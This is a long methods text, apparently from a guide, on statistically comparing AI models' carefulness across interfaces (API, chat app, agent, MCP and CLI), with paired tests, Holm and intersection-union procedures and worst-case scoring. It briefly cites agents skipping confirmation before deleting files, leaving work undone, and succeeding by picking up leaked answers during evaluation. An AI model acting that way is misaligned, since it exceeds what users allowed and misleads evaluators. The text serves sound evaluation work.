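An agent can receive its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which gives each tool a name and a fixed set of fields for the model to fill in, or through a command-line interface (CLI), where the model types commands. Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, compared the two while keeping the possible actions identical. They wrote one list of permitted operations for each test environment and generated both interfaces from it. Their software translated the model's output from either interface into the same internal action, then checked and executed it in the same way.

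Six models each attempted 334 tasks in three simulated environments (household chores, online shopping and science experiments) through both CLI and MCP, which gave 2,004 pairs of runs. The change in success rate from CLI to MCP ranged from −36.6 to +13.0 points across the 18 combinations of model and environment. MCP did better in ten and worse in eight, and the average change is close to zero, but the median size of the change is about 4 points. With 100 to 134 tasks per combination, chance could explain many of the 4-point changes, but not plausibly the 36.6-point drop.

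The paired runs diverged in 94.3% of cases, usually near the beginning. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs at temperature zero suggest that some of this would happen between two runs through the same interface. In one shopping task, the model put its search for "men's dress shirts" in single quotation marks, and the apostrophe broke the command. It retried without the apostrophe but ran out of steps before finishing, while the MCP run succeeded. Shi and colleagues then added a repair step that kept the model's chosen action and corrected only how it was written. Gemini-2.5-Flash improved in all six settings they tried, by 0.8 to 9.0 points, so part of the interface effect comes from notation alone.

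### When the gap itself moves

The main question when comparing A and B is whether the interface changes the gap between their scores. The next table shows this gap, the first model's score minus the second's, for pairs of models from the Stanford audit and the MCP study. The gap changed a lot in the first four rows and hardly changed in the last.

| Models compared | Test | Gap through one interface | Gap through the other |
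|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | sycophancy | API: +4.4 | chat: +22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | WinoGrande | API: +5.1 | chat: −0.7 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking and GPT 5.3 Instant | social bias | API: +1.3 | chat: −3.1 |
| Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B | household tasks | CLI: +11.9 | MCP: −15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | sycophancy | API: +2.2 | chat: +1.9 |

Rankings of systems also shift between interfaces. Wang and colleagues ranked their seven systems on each benchmark twice, once per interface, and the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on the factual knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where all seven scored between 92% and 96%. Tightly grouped scores can change order by chance, so the low figures are weak evidence of an interface effect. They do show that an API ranking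 is little help in comparing models with similar scores, and two versions of one product often score similarly.

The required sample size depends heavily on these shifts. If Sonnet and Haiku were discordant on 30% of the sycophancy prompts in each interface, Connor's formula would give a sample size of about 1,200 prompts to detect the 4.4-point gap through the API, and 47 to detect the 22-point gap through the chat application. An evaluator who ran a small API test, found little and stopped would have missed a large difference in the chat application, where most people use the models.

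The company therefore can't plan its chat test around a gap measured through the plain API. It should choose the gap it wants to detect in every variant, such as 12 points, and allow for a higher discordance rate in the chat application and the agent. Testing several variants can also inflate the false-alarm rate, which is a separate problem.

### Rewordings and the worst prompt

Other research keeps the interface fixed and changes the wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each query in a general benchmark and scored models by how often they beat GPT-4. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 54.9% with its best wording of each query and 9.4% with its worst. The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. Even three Llama models all had the same worst wording for only about 2% of queries.

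Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still react to wording. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave nine frontier models three simulated jobs, each with a dilemma. In one, an agent that has been told to wait for legal review detects a chemical leak. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario, keeping every relevant fact and number, and ran each paraphrase 100 times at each level of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. They designed the dilemmas so that both choices were defensible, and models probably vary less when the right action is clear.

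Differences are smaller on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues tested email assistants and included plain rewrites of each request as a control. For their main model, only one of 12 comparisons between a plain rewrite and the original was significant. Requests with a marked style had a larger effect. Indirect and formal wordings lowered success on two agent benchmarks by 10.7 to 22.4 points, mainly because the agents left out actions they should have taken.

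Small open-weight models are more sensitive to prompt changes. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using four versions of each prompt: a paraphrase, reordered instructions, added worked examples and a less explicit framing. Across the 50 model-benchmark pairs, the gap between best and worst accuracy had a median of about 20 points and ranged from 1 to 92. The 92-point gap came from a model trained to write out its reasoning. Grading may explain some of that gap, because the grader looked at the first character of multiple-choice answers. Within this size range, larger models were not reliably less sensitive.

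### Which variants to include

To support a claim that B is as careful as A in deployment, a company should compare them in every interface its customers will use, which is feasible because the list is short. Testing as many rewordings of each prompt as possible, as the rewording studies might suggest, gives the wrong kind of variety for this claim. There is no fixed list of rewordings, so if the company scores each prompt by its worst variant, the result depends heavily on how many the evaluator writes. A model that independently passes any given rewording 95% of the time will fail at least one of ten on 40% of prompts, and at least one of 50 on 92%.

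Knowing which interface a failure occurs in also helps the company decide what to release. If B skips confirmation only in the agent, the company can keep A there and release B elsewhere. A failure on one paraphrase of a prompt doesn't help with that decision, and given Cao and colleagues' findings, a different model would probably fail on a different paraphrase.

Wording still matters because customers make indirect requests. The company can account for this by drawing scenarios from real requests and keeping their range of phrasing. If it writes several versions of one scenario, it should treat them as a cluster, as described earlier.

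The company should list every product through which B will reach users and treat products as separate variants if they differ in what the model receives or can do. They can differ in system prompt, available tools, conversation history, settings or model version. A website and a phone app that send the model exactly the same input count as one variant. The plain API counts as a variant only if customers use B that way. Otherwise it can serve as a diagnostic, outside the main claim. With its four variants, 102 prompts and two arms, the company will collect 816 responses per run.

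An outside evaluator has less choice in how to query chat websites. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the sites, and they warn that terms of service may forbid automated access.

### Checking that a variant keeps the task the same

A paired comparison across variants is valid only if each variant poses the same task. Chen and colleagues used a program to check that every number and protected detail survived each rewrite, and a model judge to check that the rewrite still asked for the same thing. Two people labelled 120 of the rewrites for whether the intent was unchanged, and agreed on every one. The company should use a similar program to confirm that file names, folders and instructions reach the model intact in all four variants, since Wang and colleagues found that one chat application turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.

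The possible actions need the same care, because a model behind a plain API with no tools can't delete anything. There, "asks before deleting" would mean writing a question instead of a command for the user to run, while in the agent the same model could delete the file immediately. The company can follow Shi and colleagues by giving every variant the same operations, such as listing files, deleting a file and asking the user. It should leave out any variant whose real product has no delete function, since the scenario doesn't arise there. It also has to decide in advance how to mark a run in which the model neither deletes the file nor asks, since Chen and colleagues found agents leaving work undone.

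Grading can create a difference between variants that the models didn't cause. Karmakar and Chatterjee's fifth prompt version asked the models to reason before answering, but their grader read only the first character of each reply. On a set of science questions, this cut the measured accuracy of five models by 72% to 88%. Two ways of regrading the same replies recovered 94% and 103% of the loss on average. The company would have the same problem if its script searched replies for a question and missed confirmation boxes opened by an agent. Before comparing variants, someone should grade a sample of responses from each one by hand, including both passes and failures.

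Technical faults are harder to classify. When a broken quotation mark stops an agent from asking for confirmation, the failure is real if customers will use the same software, but an artefact if the fault exists only in the test harness. Testing the actual product avoids this ambiguity.

Finally, the company should run both arms and all variants in the same period, in mixed order, and record the model version behind each response. The noise check described earlier, a second run on the same prompts, then gives a baseline for judging differences between variants.

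## Testing several interfaces at once

Suppose the company had run its 60-prompt evaluation on all four interface variants, with one run per prompt in each. The plain API gives the 9-to-2 split from the earlier sections, and each of the other three variants gives its own split.

| Interface variant | Only A passes | Only B passes | Gap (points) | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain API | 9 | 2 | 11.7 | 0.065 |
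| System prompt | 7 | 3 | 6.7 | 0.34 |
| Chat application | 10 | 1 | 15.0 | 0.012 |
| Agent | 6 | 4 | 3.3 | 0.75 |

B trails A in all four interfaces, but only one p-value is below 0.05. The conclusion the company can draw depends on which of three claims it set out to test.

| Claim | What would make it false | Test | Correction for several tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is worse on average over the interfaces | the average gap is zero | one test on each prompt's total | none | p = 0.062 |
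| B is worse in at least one interface | no interface has a gap | four exact tests | needed | chat only, p = 0.047 |
| B is worse in every interface | at least one interface has no gap | four exact tests, all of which must reject | none | fails, p = 0.75 |

If B is worse in every interface, it is worse on average, and if it is worse on average, it is worse in at least one interface. A stronger claim can still have a smaller p-value than a weaker one, because each test uses different evidence.

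### Worse on average

A binomial test on the discordant results added up across interfaces is not a valid test of the average, because it counts several results from one prompt as separate prompts, as pooling repeat runs does. Across the four interfaces, A alone passes 32 times and B alone passes 10 times, and the invalid test on those 42 results gives p = 0.0009.

The company therefore has to look at which prompts produced the 42 results. Suppose there were 17.

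| Arm that passes alone | Interfaces in which it does | Prompts | Score of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all four | 4 | +4 |
| A | API, system prompt, chat | 2 | +3 |
| A | API, chat | 3 | +2 |
| A | one only | 4 | +1 |
| B | all four | 1 | −4 |
| B | API, system prompt, agent | 1 | −3 |
| B | system prompt, agent | 1 | −2 |
| B | agent only | 1 | −1 |

The other 43 prompts score zero. The scores add up to 22, or 9.2 points over the 240 pairs of responses. The sign-flip test described earlier for repeated runs works here too. Of the 2^17 = 131,072 patterns of signs, 4,066 give a total of 22 or more and another 4,066 give −22 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 0.062.

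The four splits alone don't determine this p-value. If the 42 results had come from 42 different prompts, the sign-flip test would also have given 0.0009. Anyone publishing results from several interfaces should therefore release the marks for each prompt.

Medical researchers have the same problem when one person answers several questions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those relatives gave on their behalf. Each pair contributed several answers per topic, which would have made the standard error of an ordinary McNemar's test too small, so the study used an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. When every pair gives the same number of answers, the adjusted statistic is the square of the total score divided by the sum of the squared scores. For the company that is 22² / 128 = 3.78, with p = 0.052. The pooled test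 divides by 42 and gives p = 0.0007. The adjusted denominator is about three times as large, which is the design effect for four results per prompt with a correlation of about 0.7.

Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, tested whether agents succeed by picking up answers during an evaluation. Each model answered each of 135 questions through four interfaces (document retrieval, tool calls, a memory store and messages from a subagent), which made 540 results per model. The interfaces searched the same documents and differed only in action names and result format. In the condition without leaked answers, Qwen2.5-32B got 389 right and Qwen2.5-14B got 362, a gap of 5.0 percentage points. Luo and Peng state that the interfaces are not "four independent replications", and they calculated the 95% interval of 0.2 to 10.2 points by resampling whole questions, keeping all four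 results for each question together.

The calculation above weights every interface equally. If 70% of the company's customers use the chat application and 10% use each of the others, the weighted gap is 12.7 points instead of 9.2. The sign-flip test also works with weighted scores, provided the company sets the weights before it sees the results. An average can also hide a serious failure. If B were 12 points worse in the agent, the interface that can delete files by itself, and 4 points better in each of the other three, the equally weighted average gap would be zero.

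### Worse in at least one interface

The chat application has the largest gap and a p-value of 0.012. The company can't report that p-value by itself, because it would have reported whichever interface came out worst. The probability of at least one false alarm, called the **familywise error rate**, is 18.5% for four independent tests that each have a 5% false-alarm rate. At the exact test's real false-alarm rate of 2.3%, it is about 9%.

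The **Bonferroni correction** divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with four interfaces each p-value must be at most 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 4 × 0.0125 = 5%, however the interfaces are related.

**Holm's procedure** gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The US FDA's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), describes the steps. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 / 4, the next with 0.05 / 3, and so on. Testing stops at the first p-value that doesn't meet its cut-off.

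| Interface variant | Exact p | Holm cut-off | Outcome | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application | 0.0117 | 0.0125 | reject | 0.047 |
| Plain API | 0.065 | 0.0167 | stop | 0.20 |
| System prompt | 0.34 | 0.025 | not tested | 0.69 |
| Agent | 0.75 | 0.05 | not tested | 0.75 |

The adjusted p-value is the original multiplied by the number of interfaces not yet tested, so readers can compare it directly with 0.05. Only the chat application's result is still significant after adjustment, but barely, since a fifth interface would have raised its adjusted p-value to 0.059.

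Holm's procedure and Bonferroni give the same result here because they apply the same cut-off to the smallest p-value. Holm's cut-off is higher from the second-smallest p-value on, so the results can differ. If the plain API split had been 7 to 0, its p-value of 0.0156 would have been above Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.0125 but below Holm's 0.0167. Holm's procedure requires no further assumptions, so there is little reason to use plain Bonferroni.

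The FDA describes several alternatives. Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's cut-offs but starts from the largest p-value, so it rejects at least as many hypotheses as Holm's procedure does. It usually controls the familywise error rate when the outcomes are positively correlated, as results from different interfaces tend to be, but this is not guaranteed. Another option is to divide the 5% unequally. If the company gave 40% of it to the chat application, because most customers use that application, the chat cut-off would be 0.02.

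Testing in a fixed sequence avoids the correction. The evaluator lists the interfaces in order of importance and tests each at the full 0.05, stopping at the first that isn't significant. If the company had put the chat application first and the plain API second, it would have rejected the null hypothesis for chat at p = 0.012 and stopped at the API. If it had put the API first, it would have stopped there and could have claimed nothing about chat. Because the order can change the conclusions, the evaluator has to record it in the plan before the evaluation begins.

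*Multiple McNemar Tests* (Westfall, Troendle and Pennello, 2010) develops a correction for this kind of data that uses the exact distributions of all the tests. It can recover some of the power lost with Bonferroni. With 10 discordant pairs, the two smallest p-values that the exact test can produce are 0.002 and 0.021, so under the null hypothesis the system-prompt and agent tests each have only a 0.2% chance of a p-value as low as chat's 0.012. The Bonferroni correction uses 1.2% for each of them. Adding the actual probabilities gives chat an adjusted p-value of 0.012 + 0.012 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 0.027, compared with 0.047 under Bonferroni. The plain API's adjusted p-value would be 0.11 at the next step, so the conclusions don't change, but the chat result is no longer close to the significance threshold.

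### What the correction costs

Correcting for the number of interfaces tested increases the number of discordant pairs needed for significance. If all d discordant pairs favour A, the p-value is 2 / 2^d, so each doubling of the number of interfaces requires one more pair.

| Interfaces | Bonferroni cut-off | Pairs needed if all favour one arm | Least lopsided split of 20 pairs that rejects | Prompts for 80% power in one interface |
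|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 15–5 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 7 | 16–4 | 117 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 16–4 | 137 |
| 8 | 0.00625 | 9 | 17–3 | 157 |

The last column uses Connor's formula with the company's planning assumptions, a 12-point gap and 18% discordance. The exact test needs somewhat more pairs. *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, a study of randomised trials with several main outcomes, recommends planning the sample size with Bonferroni even if the analysis will use a more powerful method, because the planner only has to change the significance cut-off.

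Testing four interfaces instead of one requires about 43% more prompts, so the correction is manageable when an evaluator can write them. It is a much bigger problem when the number of prompts is fixed. With 60 prompts, the exact power to detect a 12-point gap in a given interface falls from 0.50 to 0.28. If B is 12 points worse in all four interfaces and the results are independent, the company has a 73% chance of detecting the gap in at least one. If B is worse only in the agent, the chance stays near 28%.

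The number of tests to correct for depends on the **family**, the set of tests that the error rate covers. Kotawala fixed the families before seeing any p-values. Correcting for all 40 leaderboard comparisons multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11 and raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. *Benchmarking large language models*, which tests models on a Chinese radiation oncology question set, applies Holm's procedure to exact McNemar's tests in three separate families: 6 overall comparisons, 24 by subject and 90 by subsection. If every discordant question favoured the same model, a comparison would need 8 such questions to pass Holm's first step in the smallest family and 12 in the largest. Putting all 120 tests in one family would have made it much harder for the overall comparisons, which matter most, to reach significance.

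The company should correct for testing several interfaces when it wants to state, to a regulator or in public, that B is worse in the chat application. The correction protects against announcing a fault that B doesn't have. If a significant result in one interface only leads the staff to write more scenarios for it, a false alarm does little harm and the uncorrected 0.05 is the better threshold. The FDA similarly exempts exploratory outcomes from adjustment because companies don't generally use them to support conclusions.

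### Worse in every interface

To test the claim that B is worse in every interface, the company runs the four exact tests at the ordinary 0.05 cut-off and accepts the claim only if all four reject the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this an **intersection-union test**. Its p-value is the largest of the four, here 0.75, so the company does not accept the claim. One-sided tests would halve this p-value to 0.38.

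Berger (1980) gave the general argument in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* and published it as a journal article in 1982. His example was upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine separate standards, including strength, colourfastness and flammability. A buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

It may seem odd that this needs no correction when the previous claim did. The reason is that extra tests give the company more chances to fail, where before they gave it more chances to succeed:

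1. If the claim is false, there is at least one interface in which B is no worse than A. Say it is the agent.
2. The company can make the false claim only if all four tests reject, so the agent test has to reject.
3. The agent test rejects wrongly at most 5% of the time, whatever happens in the other three interfaces and however they are correlated.

A company that claims a fault in every interface only when all four tests reject still needs the ordinary 0.05 cut-off for each test. If B were equal to A in all four interfaces and the tests were independent, all four would reject by chance about 6 times in a million. An evaluator could then raise each cut-off to 0.47 and still make a false claim only 5% of the time. But if B is much worse in three interfaces and equal in the agent, those three tests will almost certainly reject, so with the 0.47 cut-off the company would falsely claim a fault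 in every interface 47% of the time. Berger shows that with the ordinary cut-off, the false-claim rate reaches its maximum of exactly 5% in this uneven case. The FDA rejects even small increases, to 0.06 or 0.07, for trials that must succeed on several outcomes.

Requiring every test to reject lowers power, because a single non-rejection leaves the claim unsupported. If four independent tests each have a power of 0.80, all four reject with probability 0.80^4 = 0.41.

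| Interfaces | Chance that all reject if each test has power 0.80 | Power each needs for a joint 0.80 | Prompts (Connor's formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 96 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 125 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 154 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 181 |

These figures assume independent tests and a true gap of 12 points in every interface. Under the same assumptions, the company's test with 60 prompts had a power of 0.50 in each interface, which gave it about a 6% chance of supporting the claim. Because of this loss of power, the FDA advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two outcomes.

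Testing the average effect gives much more power than requiring a significant result on every interface. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* simulated trials in which every patient received both treatments, with two outcomes correlated at 0.4. When each outcome had 72% power, the chance of success on both was 56%, while a single test of the overall effect had 85% power. When the effects were unequal, with powers of 87% and 51%, the chance of success on both fell to 47%, and the overall test stayed at 85%. A company that mainly wants to know whether B is worse for its customers as a whole should test the average and report the four separate gaps alongside it.

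### How correlation between interfaces changes the figures

Independence is the extreme case. The same 60 scenarios go through every interface, so a prompt that separates the arms in one will often separate them in another. In the company's data, the correlation between two interfaces' scores ranges from 0.48 for chat and the agent to 0.90 for chat and the plain API. Correlation makes the tests more likely to reject together, which lowers the familywise error rate and raises the chance that all four reject. The next table shows both effects for four tests, using a normal approximation with the same correlation between every pair.

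| Correlation | At least one false alarm, no correction | All four reject, each with power 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 66% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% |

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, so it is stricter than necessary when the correlation is high. *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* finds the same pattern in simulated trials with four outcomes. It also finds that uncorrected false alarms increase with more outcomes and lower correlation. An evaluator can take the correlation into account with a bootstrap version of the method by Westfall and colleagues.

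Correlation changes the required sample size less than the last column might suggest. *Sample size determination in clinical trials with multiple co‐primary binary endpoints* (Sozu, Sugimoto and Hamasaki, 2010) calculates how many patients a trial needs to succeed on several pass/fail outcomes at once. The documentation for the twoCoprimary software, *Two Binary Co-Primary Endpoints (Asymptotic Methods)*, recalculates these results for two outcomes, each with success rates of 70% under treatment and 50% without it, and a target joint power of 80%.

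| Correlation between the two outcomes | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 124 |
| 0 | 122 |
| 0.3 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 116 |
| 0.8 | 109 |

A single outcome would need about 93 patients per group. Compared with independence, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of patients needed by only 5%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it by 11%, though the documentation calls the effect substantial. This pattern should also hold for paired prompts, because it comes from the way the tests combine, but the absolute numbers don't carry over because these trials had separate groups of patients. The company would therefore do well to plan as if its interfaces were independent. It would write a few more prompts than necessary but wouldn't have to guess a correlation.

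Sozu and colleagues also found that correlation matters little when the effects differ in size. In the recalculated figures, detecting a 10-point effect on one outcome takes 329 patients per group, and detecting a 20-point effect on another takes 82. Detecting both still takes 329, because a trial with enough patients to detect the smaller effect is almost certain to detect the larger one.

The interface with the smallest gap determines how many prompts the company needs to support the "every interface" claim. If the agent's true gap were as small as the 3.3 points observed, Connor's formula would require about 1,200 prompts for the agent alone. The company should first consider whether it needs this claim, since it can withhold B from the interfaces where B is worse without showing that B is worse on all of them.

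### "No worse in any interface"

A developer who wants to release B will usually want to claim the opposite, that B is no worse than A in any interface. This claim is false if B is meaningfully worse in even one interface, so the intersection-union test applies here too. B has to pass a separate test in each interface, at the uncorrected cut-off, showing that any shortfall is smaller than an agreed margin. A later section explains how to set the margin.

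Suppose B is exactly as careful as A and has an 80% chance of passing the test in each interface. If the tests in four interfaces are independent, B would pass all four only 41% of the time, so this release rule would hold back a good model more often than not. The remedy is again to use more prompts, enough to give each interface's test a power of about 0.95.

A lack of significant results from the four ordinary exact tests with Holm's procedure doesn't justify releasing B. The procedure tests whether B is worse in at least one interface, and failing to show that it is doesn't establish that B is no worse in any of them. With 60 prompts, if a model skipped confirmation 12 points more often in the agent alone, the agent's test would fail to detect the difference about 72% of the time.

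The shortcut also makes B more likely to be released as interfaces are added to the evaluation, because each one tightens the correction and makes a real fault harder to detect. With eight interfaces, B could fail eight prompts in the agent that A passes there, and pass none that A fails, without a significant result at the first step of Holm's procedure. If B instead has to pass in every interface, adding one can only make release harder.

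## Scoring each prompt by its worst interface

The company can avoid running four separate tests by combining each prompt's four results into one **worst-case score**. An arm passes a prompt only if it asks for confirmation in every interface. If a pass is 1 and a fail is 0, the score is the product of the four results.

*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) proposes the same measure for multiple-choice questions, under the name "worst accuracy". A question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every tested order of the answer options. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and a model that has an even chance on every question both average 50%, but the second has a much lower worst accuracy.

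Each arm again has one mark per prompt, so the exact test applies as it did to a single interface, with no correction for multiple tests. To calculate the scores, the company needs the results where the arms agreed. Suppose that on the 17 prompts where the arms differed in at least one interface, both passed in the remaining interfaces. Suppose also that, of the other 43 prompts, both arms passed 40 in every interface and failed three in every interface.

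| | B passes in all four | B fails in at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes in all four** | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| **A fails in at least one** | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | 44 | 16 | 60 |

The gap is 15 points, and the 13-to-4 split gives an exact p-value of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the test on the average of the four interfaces. But the result depends on a single prompt. If both arms had also failed one of the 13 prompts in some other interface, that prompt would have become a tie, and the resulting 12-to-4 split would have given 0.077.

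### The worst-case score and the worst variant

The worst variant is the single interface with the lowest pass rate over all prompts. Its pass rate is usually higher than the worst-case score.

| Arm | Plain API | System prompt | Chat application | Agent | Worst variant | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| B | 80.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% | 85.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |

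An arm's worst-case score can't be higher than its pass rate on its worst variant, because every prompt it fails there also counts as a failure in the score. The two are equal for A because every prompt that A passes in the agent also passes in the other interfaces. B fails 13 prompts in the chat application and three more only in other interfaces.

*IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models protect other people's personal information, reports a worst-variant figure, the lowest accuracy for any combination of question and phrasing. With a Qwen model as grader, this minimum ranged from 3.7% to 65.1% across models, while mean accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 81.0%. Cao and colleagues applied the worst-case score to graded answers by taking the worst wording for each query and then averaging. On their benchmark, Gemma-1.1-7B had a slightly higher average than Llama-2-70B-chat (31.0% against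 29.2%) but a slightly lower worst-case score (8.7% against 9.4%).

### Prompts needed when results are independent

Start with the simplest case, in which all prompts are equally hard and every result is independent of the others. An arm that passes with probability p in each of k interfaces passes in all of them with probability p^k. Kotawala's formula then gives the number of prompts for 80% power. With no shared difficulty between the arms, the variance in that formula is the sum of the two arms' separate variances:

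n = 7.84 × [P_A (1 − P_A) + P_B (1 − P_B)] / (P_A − P_B)²

where P_A and P_B are the two worst-case pass rates and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)².

The composite endpoint in medical trials is a close parallel. It counts a patient as having an event if any of several things happens, such as death, a heart attack or readmission to hospital. Bofill Roig and Gómez Melis (2018), in *A new approach for sizing trials with composite binary endpoints*, use the same variance for trials with two separate groups of patients. They also point out that a composite endpoint needs only one test, and so no correction for multiple testing.

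The next table compares four ways of analysing a comparison, using the normal approximation. The exact test needs somewhat more prompts.

| True pass rates, A and B | One interface | Average of four | Worst-case score | Four corrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% in every interface | 432 | 108 | 118 | 234 |
| 95% and 85% in one interface, both 95% in the rest | 138 | 361 | 372 | 196 |
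| 30% and 20% in every interface | 291 | 73 | 1,788 | 158 |

The single-interface figure in the second row assumes that the evaluator already knows which interface has the fault. The last column uses the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0125. Power in that column is the chance of a significant result in the faulty interface or, where B is worse in every interface, in at least one of them.

When failures are rare on every interface, an arm's chance of failing a prompt on at least one of four interfaces is nearly the sum of its four separate chances. A's failure rate rises from 5% to 18.5% and B's from 10% to 34.4%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 15.8. The gap grows by a factor of 3.2 and the standard deviation by only about 1.7, so the company would need 118 prompts instead of 432.

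This requires fewer prompts but not fewer responses. Running 432 prompts on one interface takes 864 responses for the two arms, and running 118 prompts on four interfaces takes 944.

The advantage disappears when models fail often. An arm with a 30% pass rate in each interface passes all four interfaces on 0.8% of prompts, and one with a 20% pass rate does so on 0.16%, so a 10-point gap in each interface shrinks to less than one point. With 1,788 prompts, the exact test would have about 17 discordant pairs.

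The next table shows where the change happens, for a small gap that is the same in all four interfaces.

| Pass rate in each interface | Worst-case pass rate | What a 1-point gap becomes | Prompts needed, relative to one interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 3.4 points | 0.27 |
| 80% | 41% | 2.0 points | 0.36 |
| 63% | 16% | 1.0 point | 0.57 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.5 points | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.8% | 0.1 points | 3.3 |

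Averaging the four interfaces gives 0.25 in the last column at every pass rate. Under independence, scoring by the worst interface therefore never takes fewer prompts than averaging here, but it takes nearly as few when pass rates are above about 90%.

A low baseline can also make a model look robust. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured how much accuracy changes when meaningless text precedes a question. GPT-4.1 seemed stable on the very hard questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but it answered only 3.8% of them correctly without the added text, so it had little accuracy to lose.

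In the second row, B is 10 points worse in one interface and equal to A in the other three. Including those three weakens the comparison, because B's extra failures count only on prompts that it passes in all three, so the gap falls from 10 points to 8.6. Both arms also fail at random in these interfaces, usually on different prompts, which raises the discordance rate from 18.5% to 35.6%. Testing the four interfaces separately would take about half as many prompts, even with the correction.

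### Harmless variants still cause failures

Variants that leave average accuracy unchanged can still change many individual results. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models the same 433 questions in two languages. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both, but each model answered 13.6% to 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one language. A worst-case score, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in both languages, would be lower than average accuracy by half that share, or 7 to 10 points.

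Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks, using ten different texts. They asked each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 2.1 points overall, but it fell by an average of 26.2 points on the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Gains on other questions offset much of this loss. An average over variants lets such gains and losses cancel, but a worst-case score counts only the losses.

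These changes also tend to affect different questions for different models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes averaged zero across pairs of models. The two arms of a worst-case comparison may therefore fail different prompts for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under test, and each prompt that only one arm fails becomes a discordant pair. The models Zhang and colleagues compared mostly came from different developers, so two versions of one model might share more of these failures.

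### When the interfaces agree

Results from real interfaces are correlated, as the company's were. In the extreme case, an arm gives the same result for a prompt in every interface. Its worst-case score then equals its result in any of them, so the company needs 432 prompts, the same number as if it had tested a single interface.

For two interfaces, Bofill Roig and Gómez Melis give an exact formula for intermediate cases. With failure rates f₁ and f₂ and a correlation r between the two marks, the chance of at least one failure is

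1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) − r × √[f₁ f₂ (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

For A, with a 5% failure rate in each interface, this gives a worst-interface failure rate of 9.8% if the correlation is 0, 7.4% if it is 0.5 and 5% if it is 1. For B, the rates are 19%, 14.5% and 10%. The gap between A and B shrinks from 9.3 points to 7.1 and then 5, and the required sample rises from 222 prompts to 297 and then 432. Bofill Roig and Gómez Melis prove that a higher correlation requires a larger trial when events are uncommon and the treatment reduces each of them.

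They also warn that trials rarely report the correlation, which makes composite rates hard to guess. TACTICS-TIMI 18, a large heart trial, planned for events in 22% of its comparison group and a 25% relative reduction with treatment, but observed a 19% event rate and a 20% reduction. The plan called for 1,720 patients, and the lower event rate alone would have required at least 2,000. Bofill Roig, Cortés Martínez and Gómez Melis (2020), in *Decision tool and Sample Size Calculator for Composite Endpoints*, call the belief that a composite endpoint always gives more power a common fallacy.

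With four interfaces, one pairwise correlation no longer determines the answer, so simulation is easier than algebra. The simulation below gives each prompt one difficulty shared by both arms and another specific to each arm, then adds independent noise for each interface.

```
function worst_case_power(n, rates_A, rates_B, shared, own, trials):
    rejections = 0
    repeat trials times:
        only_A = 0
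        only_B = 0
        repeat n times:                       # one prompt
            difficulty = random_normal()
            for arm in (A, B):
                quirk = random_normal()
                passed[arm] = true
                for each interface v:
                    x = sqrt(shared) * difficulty
                      + sqrt(own) * quirk
                      + sqrt(1 - shared - own) * random_normal()
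                    if x > normal_quantile(rates[arm][v]):
                        passed[arm] = false
            if passed[A] and not passed[B]: only_A = only_A + 1
            if passed[B] and not passed[A]: only_B = only_B + 1
        if exact_p(only_A, only_B) <= 0.05:
            rejections = rejections + 1
    return rejections / trials
```

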